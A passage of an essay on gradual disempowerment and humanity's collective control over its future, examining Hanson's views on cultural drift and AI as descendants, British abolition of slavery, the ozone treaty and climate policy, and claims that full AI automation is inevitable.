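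Other critics ask why maladaptation is bad. Selection favours customs that last, which need not be kind, true or pleasant. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that it might be acceptable for more fertile groups to inherit the future, and that people who value the search for truth could protect it by narrower means. Hanson answers that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything else it cares about. This is a good reason to avoid extinction but a weak reason to maximise growth. His complaint about activists would also apply to the campaigners who ended Britain's slave trade, whose success few people would now want to reverse.

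Hanson would prefer that people steer cultural change deliberately instead of leaving it to accidental selection. They would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by studying companies, and build governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given. The hardest part would be getting people to care more about whether their culture lasts. He is not hopeful, and according to a summary of another Overcoming Bias post, most possible solutions would give humanity "little conscious collective control over its future".

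Hanson's gloomy account therefore supports the objection. People never controlled the process that once kept their norms workable, and now they have lost it. But his account also shows why a lack of control is not reassuring. The old process worked through the deaths of whole communities, and only a society with some collective control could find a gentler substitute.

### AI systems as humanity's descendants

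Hanson worries much less about AI than about falling fertility. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future AI systems will be humanity's descendants. He counts anything that shapes behaviour and gets passed on as a person's "genes", and points out that for thousands of years most of this has been culture, not DNA. He says developers are giving AI systems human traits such as humour, friendship and a regard for law, and that those systems will pass the same traits on to their successors. He thinks evolution favours creatures that are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, including strange ones, and that people who fear AI are treating their descendants as rivals.

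He equates demanding fully aligned AI with demanding permanent mind control, a power no generation has had over the next. A medieval villager would be appalled by much of what Europeans now believe, but could not have prevented it. If people never controlled their descendants' values, it seems unreasonable to insist on controlling the values of AI.

Readers of Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected to Hanson's use of "descendant". They said that biologists normally use the word for biological offspring, and that people love their grandchildren for reasons that do not extend to everything they have influenced. The objection is sound, because a definition cannot give anyone a reason to welcome being replaced, even though Hanson can define "descendant" broadly enough to include AI systems, and in that post includes novels and even pebbles that someone has kicked.

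Hanson has a stronger argument that does not depend on the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training reveals little about the goals an AI system will have in new circumstances. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same would be true of any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones. On this argument, if change on that scale destroys everything of value, humanity was already heading for disaster.

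The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's position in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. In his reconstruction, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. If neither expectation is true, the extra fear is only prejudice in favour of one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the dispute is over whether either expectation is true, and Hanson's critics have a specific reason to think at least one is.

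Until now, every change in culture has had to pass through human minds and bodies. People can adopt a great range of beliefs, but they all get hungry, feel pain and become attached to their children. A culture that ignores these needs has to work to suppress them, and its members are tempted to leave. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one reader similarly argues that selection starting from humans produces modified humans. An AI system might share human values at first, since it learns from what people have written, but later versions need not be constrained by the hunger, pain and affection that have limited human cultures.

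To last, a culture has also had to keep enough people alive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. They could grow only by attracting converts and taking in orphans, and only a handful remain. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits the 2025 paper with adding that cultures have also had to keep people productive, a limit that AI could remove.

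These limits were loose enough that people kept slaves for thousands of years and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. A villager who feared what future generations might believe would sometimes have been right. The limits didn't give anyone control over the distant future, but they did ensure that whatever came next would be livable for at least some people.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks how sure people are that human descendants would be much less likely than AI systems to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed far faster than it does now. Nobody can be certain, but young people have usually had reasons not to kill older people that an AI system may not have. They have loved their parents, needed older people's knowledge, and expected to grow old themselves.

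Hanson thinks cultural drift might end soon after AI systems replace humans throughout the economy, because competition among businesses would again eliminate bad norms. The resulting culture could be adaptive in his sense, since it would grow and last, even if its norms left people hungry.

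## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery

People sometimes set out to change a custom and succeed. In 1787 a small group in London began campaigning against the slave trade, which many Britons disliked but took for granted. By 1838 Parliament had banned British slave trading and freed about 800,000 people in the colonies. This is the case most often cited as proof that a society can change course for moral reasons.

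Disapproval of slavery had achieved little by itself. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares it to the way many people today think it wrong to kill animals for food but eat them anyway. He argues that the American Revolution changed this. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side meant to free anyone, but the quarrel made slavery seem like somebody's fault rather than just how the world worked, so opposing it became a way to show virtue.

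### Twenty years to ban the trade

Quakers provided much of the campaign's money. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, gathered evidence and supporters, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the campaigners sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population and more than the number of people who had voted for that Parliament.

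Many people also stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Clarkson estimated their number at 300,000, or about 3% of Britain's population. According to one popular pamphlet, a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by going without for 21 months. But other buyers more than made up for the boycott, and sugar production in the slave colonies reached a record in 1805, so the campaigners needed a law to end the trade.

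The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords stalled. The French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, had risen up in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Britain sent an army to seize Saint-Domingue and preserve slavery there, but withdrew in 1798 after losing thousands of soldiers. The colony became independent as Haiti in 1804.

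By then Napoleon had restored slavery in other French colonies, so British conservatives no longer saw abolition as a French idea. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, and the next government included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. It got abolition through Parliament in 1807 and lost office within weeks. Brown told 80,000 Hours that these politicians had come to power for reasons unrelated to slavery.

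### Correcting a mistake

The campaigners expected slavery itself to fade after 1807. They reasoned that planters who could no longer buy replacements for workers who died would depend more on the ones they had, and so would have to treat them better. However, Kaufmann and Pape report that planters treated enslaved people no better than before. Employers who need workers have a reason to look after them mainly when the workers can withhold their work, as the pickers on Alexander's coffee plantation can. But enslaved workers who tried to leave risked a whipping or worse.

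In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, to free everyone enslaved under British rule. Enslaved people in Jamaica made emancipation urgent in December 1831, when tens of thousands of them stopped work or rebelled. Militias led by planters killed hundreds and burned the churches of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. These reprisals disgusted much of the British public.

A reform of Parliament in 1832 then gave the campaigners more power. Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the movement, now made up about 21% of the electorate, though still only about one man in seven could vote. Between 140 and 200 candidates who had promised to support emancipation won seats. In 1833 the campaigners presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters.

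Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that year. It gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the people it freed work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years. The compensation was about 5% of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because it implied that people could be legitimate property. Apprenticeship worked badly because owners went on mistreating the apprentices, who were no longer willing to work under coercion. After another round of petitions, the government ended the scheme in 1838.

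So the campaigners twice saw that a victory had not produced the result they wanted, and went back to Parliament to change that. This is stronger evidence of collective control than the 1807 vote alone, which could have been luck.

### Stopping other countries' ships

Britain also tried to end other countries' slave trade. It signed treaties with several of them, but slave traders sailed under the flag of a country that hadn't agreed to let the Royal Navy search its ships. Between 1811 and 1850, traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade.

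According to Marginal Revolution's summary of research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, the naval patrols used over 14% of the British fleet at their peak, around 1850. Over the whole campaign they captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, only one for every fourteen people shipped during four decades of the campaign alone. Britain's threats against Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, achieved more than the patrols. The trade shrank dramatically only after Brazil passed a law against it in 1850, and Brazil did so under pressure, after British warships had entered its harbours that summer and burned slave ships.

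### Was slavery already dying?

Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that British slavery ended for economic reasons. He claimed that the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and that Britain's new industrialists wanted free trade instead of a system that protected the planters. If he was right, slavery would have ended without the campaigners, and the case supports the no-influence version of the objection.

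Drescher (1977) replied in *Econocide* that slavery was at the height of its potential when public pressure forced Parliament to act against Britain's own economic interests. The trade figures support him. British ships carried 52% of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after Britain banned the trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly 25%, while competing slave economies increased theirs by more than 210%. Brown also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

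The claim that Britain abandoned a failing business no longer has much support, but parts of Drescher's argument are still disputed. Petley dates the planters' difficulties from the 1780s and notes that recent research has reopened the debate about their decline. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Drescher should have separated profitability from the colonies' other weaknesses, because an economy can be profitable but badly unbalanced.

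Economic change could still have helped in another way, by giving opponents of slavery more power. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade, and found that parishes sent more of them as they industrialized. Factories might have been drawn to towns that were already liberal, so Figueroa and Fouka used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century watermills to predict where industry would grow, and still found the link.

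They also studied how members of Parliament voted in 1833. Industrialists were more likely than other members to favour low compensation for owners and better conditions for apprentices. They had little to lose, since only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to a plantation, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But self-interest doesn't explain all the votes. Members with noble titles were no keener on abolition than others, though only 7% of them had links to a plantation. Industrialists also talked more about fairness and preventing harm, even in debates on other subjects.

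The campaigners had a moral aim, and the outcome depended on it, but they owed some of their power to an industrial revolution that nobody had planned for this purpose. They also needed luck in Parliament, where Wilberforce could rely on only about thirty committed members of the Commons before 1807. Kaufmann and Pape argue that many conservatives gave way on the slave trade because they wanted to look responsive to the public and found this less threatening than giving more people the vote. In 1807, at least, the public got its way partly because its wishes suited an elite, much as Gilens and Page believe happens in the United States.

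### What Britain paid

Abolition would be weak evidence that moral aims can overcome economic interests if it had cost Britain nothing. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, the sum of eight kinds of loss.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
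| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Less business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95%, a discrepancy that Kaufmann and Pape do not explain. A larger uncertainty is in the business that British firms lost, which makes up over three-quarters of the cost. Estimating it requires guessing how much they would have traded if Britain had never acted. The government's spending on compensation and on suppressing the trade comes to only 0.14%.

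Even if the lost business was half as large as estimated, the total would be about 1.2% of national income. Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, gave 1%. About 5,000 British people also died in the effort to suppress the trade, mostly from disease.

Some supporters knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 metalworkers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. For most people, though, signing a petition required almost no sacrifice, as Brown points out, because slavery was far away. The public's willingness to pay also had limits. For years Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, where free workers now grew it. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out the difference. Sugar became cheaper in Britain, and planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to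 meet the demand.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Brown thinks the least likely step was that a movement formed at all. Nobody had organized a national campaign against slavery before, and he doubts that the issue would have entered politics in the same way without the quarrel over America. Once the movement existed and kept trying, some kind of success became far more likely. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery might have survived to the present. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) explains that Brown puts more emphasis on the unusual moment, and MacAskill on the choices that activists made in it.

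Others argue that industrial societies would have given up slavery eventually, because machines would have taken over the drudgery and complex work needs willing workers. But slaves did complex work as officials in the Roman Empire, and slave owners have also wanted servants, soldiers and victims for sexual exploitation. Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial country, used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War. Brown finds it more plausible that democracy would have ended slavery by giving the vote to people who were too poor to own slaves and resented those who did. Even so, most white men in the United States could already vote, and ending slavery there still took a civil war.

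We can't cleanly test whether slavery would have ended without Britain, because abolition spread around the world in a single wave. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, before the London campaign began, and the Haitians freed themselves, so Brown goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Slavery would probably have ended in some places without the British campaign, but it is much less clear that it would have become illegal everywhere, since Saudi Arabia abolished it only in 1962.

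If abolition was inevitable, the campaigners affected only when it happened. The timing still mattered enormously to the 800,000 enslaved people, many of whom would have died in slavery if abolition had come thirty years later. But people would have had no say in where society ended up in the long run.

If abolition could have failed, people did influence the long run, though influencing it is not the same as controlling it. Brown believes that the British movement would have developed differently if Clarkson had died of smallpox at age six. If he is right, the outcome depended on chance as well as on what people wanted. Brown's account suggests that a group can steer society once it has organized around an aim, but that nothing ensures such a group will form in time.

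### Whose control?

Enslaved people had the most at stake but no vote in any of these decisions. According to Brown, none of the leading abolitionists took much interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves, and nearly all expected them to keep working after they were free. The 1833 Act compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved.

Enslaved people influenced the outcome by other means, including revolt, escape and refusing to work. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral campaigners with the end of slavery while neglecting revolution, war and the payments to owners. The criticism is fair for Haiti. In the British case, the revolts and the campaign worked together, because the Jamaican rebels made slavery look dangerous to keep and the campaigners used the planters' brutality to win votes.

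It is therefore misleading to say that humanity decided to end slavery. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* cite historian Adam Hochschild's estimate that well over three-quarters of all people alive at the end of the eighteenth century were in some form of slavery or serfdom. A baseline from that time would mostly measure how much control a minority had, including its control over everyone else. In 1833 some of that minority used their power to free people who could not vote and had no way to make Parliament free them. Parliament had protected their owners for the previous two centuries.

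## The ozone layer and the climate

Gases that destroy ozone or trap heat spread around the world, so each country's emissions harm the others. Britain could send warships against slave traders, but no country can force all the others to stop emitting these gases. Governments adopted a treaty to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987 and one on climate change in 1992. They have since phased out nearly all of those chemicals, but the world's greenhouse gas emissions have grown by roughly half.

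### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they neither burn nor poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous, because they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then break down more ozone, repeating the cycle tens of thousands of times. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would mean more deaths.

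Americans began buying fewer spray cans, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs in most of them. But other uses grew, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was rising again. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland had expected gradual thinning over many decades, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

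Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten more years. As the evidence grew, members tightened the treaty. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010.

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is healing much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

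Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. It reports that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. The next full UN assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

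In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the treaty. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would keep growing by 3% a year, and estimated that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and production might have slowed for other reasons.

### Correcting the treaty

Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and later turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed in Kigali to cut those as well. This should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according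 to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Members have also dealt with cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists could detect the cheating because anyone could measure the gas in the air. Governments may not have that advantage in an agreement on AI.

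This monitoring has gaps. Measurements of HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases that the treaty covers, do not match what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members asked for more research on the discrepancy at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Factories still use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials. Leaks of these chemicals and pollution from space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

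Still, governments have spent almost forty years finding problems with the treaty and fixing many of them. Like the British abolitionists who returned to Parliament, they had an aim and kept adjusting their methods when the results fell short.

### Why ten countries might all refuse, or all agree

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why countries struggle to cooperate on such problems and how a well-designed treaty can help. The main difficulty is that a country benefits from others' efforts even if it does nothing itself.

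Suppose ten countries each decide whether to give up a harmful gas. A country that gives it up loses 5, and every country, including that one, gains 1. A country that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 4. If all ten act, each loses 5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 5. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 4 if it does nothing. As in other competitions that nobody wants, all ten therefore do nothing, although they would all prefer that everybody acted.

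Now suppose that the countries that give up the gas form a treaty and stop trading with those that don't. Each broken trade link lowers both countries' totals by 1. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins gets *k* + 1 in benefits, loses 5 by giving up the gas, and loses 9 − *k* in trade with the countries outside. Its total is (*k* + 1) − 5 − (9 − *k*), or 2*k* − 13. If it stays out, it gets *k* in benefits and loses *k* in trade, for a total of 0.

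| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

With the trade ban, a country gains by joining only if at least seven others have joined. No country therefore wants to join first, but once all have joined, none wants to leave. The ban then costs nothing, because there are no countries left to use it against.

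The countries still have to get from the first situation to the second. One way is to write a treaty that takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it. A country can then ratify early without risk, because it has no obligations until there are enough members to make joining worthwhile. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

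The treaty also required members to stop trading CFCs, and later products that contained them, with countries outside it. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

A threat to stop trading works only if others believe it. In the example, each member loses 1 when it cuts off an outsider, so it might be tempted to keep trading. Barrett argues that the threat over ozone was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If they had kept buying CFCs from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, and they would have lost the business without protecting the ozone layer.

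The ten countries in the example are identical, but real countries had very different interests. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, so the United States had good reason to act alone.

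China and India were closer to the situation in the example. Few of their people owned a refrigerator, and they wanted to use cheap CFCs as they grew richer. They joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, which in effect reduced the 5 in the example. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, including $335 million left over.

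### Control that was missing at first

The countries in the example want the same things whether none or all of them have joined the treaty. Ten self-interested states can control the gas, though someone who saw them before the treaty might conclude that they never could.

Real governments were in a similar position in the early 1980s. People were influencing the ozone layer by destroying it, but the world had no means of directing what happened to it. By the mid-1990s the world had a treaty, scientific panels, a fund and a threat that discouraged countries from staying out. Governments had acquired collective control over the chemicals that destroy ozone, even though they still bargained for their own advantage and humanity had not become a single agent.

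This weakens the no-agent version of the objection, which is that humanity cannot control its future because it is not unified. People may lack control over something because they haven't yet built the institution they need. The baseline for gradual disempowerment may therefore have to include people's ability to gain control as well as the control they already have. If AI made it harder for governments to reach and enforce agreements, people could lose the chance to solve problems they haven't solved yet.

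Countries can also lose control they have gained. If three of the ten countries left the treaty together, each of the seven remaining members would have a total of −1. Any of them could raise its own total to 0 by leaving, so the treaty would probably collapse, even though everyone would be worse off than before.

### Slower progress on carbon

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarizes the latest annual report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

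The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but that total CO2 emissions, which also include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary. Countries' pledges would reduce this only to 2.6°C, Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports.

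When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3–3.5°C, according to UNEP's 2025 report. The projections have fallen by 0.2–0.7°C in about a decade, though part of the change comes from improved methods. This improvement is much smaller than governments said they wanted. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. To limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

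CFCs were much easier to restrict than fossil fuels. In the mid-1980s one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, yet CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue. Fossil fuels provide roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Some governments depend on income from selling them, and almost everybody uses them to travel, keep warm or grow food.

The higher cost makes a treaty harder to sustain. Suppose giving up the gas costs each of the ten countries 9 instead of 5. Each still gains 1 if all ten act. But even with the trade ban, a country now gains by joining only if all nine others have joined, so a single country that stays out can make the treaty collapse.

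Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to carbon than to CFCs. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members considered restricting goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Restrictions based on carbon have this problem too, since a steel beam looks the same whether the mill ran on coal or wind power.

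Since January 2026, the European Union has tried to solve this problem with a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler method in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries with strict climate policies would put the same small tariff on everything they import from countries without them, so nobody would have to measure the carbon in each product. In his model, small tariffs were enough to hold together a large group of countries, but this became much harder as the required emissions cuts grew more expensive.

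The Paris Agreement has no such penalty. Each country chooses its own target and can miss it or leave the agreement without losing any trade. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Mistakes with carbon are also harder to undo. Once countries stop releasing CFCs, natural processes gradually remove them and the ozone layer recovers. But much of the CO2 that people release will stay in the air for centuries unless they remove it. According to the Global Carbon Project, a year of carbon removal worldwide, excluding forest planting and similar conventional methods, now offsets less than half an hour of fossil emissions.

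### Did cheap technology do the work?

The ozone treaty may have succeeded because chemical companies had already found substitutes for CFCs. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before governments adopted the treaty. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would bring in more money. If the substitutes were going to replace CFCs anyway, governments only formalised what the industry had already decided, which would support the no-influence version of the objection.

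The timing of DuPont's research suggests that the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. It stopped around 1980, when the threat faded, and started again in 1986, when the threat returned. The likely substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal and cheap. Some electronics firms that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found cheaper methods once they had to look for them.

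The substitutes still mattered, because governments might have refused to ban CFCs if it had meant giving up refrigeration. Policy and technology each made the other easier, so neither deserves all the credit.

A similar dispute concerns the recent slowdown in carbon emissions. Since 2015, solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary. The Global Carbon Project says that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Many people buy solar panels simply because they are cheap. If the price would have fallen without climate policy, the people who worked for that policy had less effect than they think.

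But public money paid for much of the fall in price. In the 1970s, solar panels were so expensive that they were practical mainly for satellites and remote places. American and Japanese government programmes supported early research and sales. From 2000, Germany guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and electricity customers paid the extra cost. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply this market, with help from their government, and learned to make panels more cheaply.

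The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Early subsidies therefore helped later buyers, including buyers in countries that had paid no subsidies. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012.

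Much like a country that acts alone in the example, Germany's customers paid most of the cost and shared the benefit with everyone. But they also lowered the cost for others. If the cost of giving up the gas fell from 5 to 0.5, each country would gain 0.5 by acting alone, and nobody would need a treaty. A few countries can therefore help solve a global problem without waiting for the rest to agree.

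It is less clear how far anyone was in control. German campaigners wanted to replace coal and nuclear power, and many hoped that a bigger market would make solar panels cheaper. China now accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, but it built those industries partly to gain exports and jobs and to depend less on imported oil and gas.

Emissions from oil are on course to fall by 1.9% in 2026, which the Global Carbon Project attributes mainly to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted supplies and raised prices. This part of the good news has nothing to do with climate policy, and emissions may rise again when oil becomes cheaper. Cheap solar panels don't close existing coal plants, and emissions from coal are likely to grow by 0.6% this year.

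## The development of advanced AI

People develop advanced AI deliberately, and a handful of companies do most of the work. It should therefore be easier to find out whether anyone is choosing how fast AI develops and what it will be for than it is with climate change, which is a side effect of activities such as driving, cooking and making steel. However, some of the people developing AI say that their choices make little difference.

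### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give the fullest version of this view. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all the work in the economy. In their view, humanity is much more like a stream running into a valley than a captain steering a ship. They argue that people can put obstacles in the way of technological development but can't change where it ends up.

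Their argument begins with how inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier steps are in place, the next invention tends to come quickly, often from several people at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. If any of these inventors had given up, somebody else would soon have done the same.

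When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find whatever their beliefs.

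Attempts to hold back useful technologies have also failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have curbed nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them.

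Barnett and colleagues argue that AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. They also doubt that people can settle for AI that only assists workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. In a piece that ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, they say full automation would be good because it would bring great wealth and longer lives.

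### How much of this is true

The cases of Hall and Héroult, and of Bell and Gray, show that no single inventor was indispensable. But the inventors in each pair drew on the same science and hoped to sell to much the same customers. Their cases show what happens when many people want an invention, but they don't show whether a society could decide against one.

The Aztecs are better evidence because they had no contact with Europe until the Spanish arrived. However, Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that they put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. This is usually explained by their lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that they could still have used handcarts. So societies sometimes leave an efficient solution unused, though this example is little comfort, since the Spanish conquered the Aztecs within a few years.

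Drago's strongest objection is that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If a technology spreads, they can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if people decline it, they can say that it didn't. For example, almost everyone has refrained from human cloning, but they reply that one generation of restraint means little because cloning would take many decades to give a country an edge. That is a reasonable point about cloning, but a fair test of their theory would require naming the decisive technologies in advance.

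Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons from being developed but have had a good deal of success in limiting who has them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Similar limits on AI could matter more for gradual disempowerment than whether the technology exists, since people would lose influence by handing work and decisions to AI, and they could hand over more or less.

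Drago also argues that people can change which technology is the most competitive, as governments did by subsidising solar panels that nobody would otherwise have bought. AI had similar help when OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. These examples are better evidence that people can speed up a technology than that they can slow one down. A few donors can bring an invention forward on their own, but delaying one requires nearly everyone who could build it to hold back.

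Mechanize has an interest in concluding that automation is inevitable, because engineers who believe this have less reason to refuse to work on it. Drago asks why the company needs to recruit anyone if the outcome is certain. Barnett and colleagues answer that they only hope to bring it about sooner. Their interest is a good reason to check their examples, but it doesn't make their conclusion wrong.

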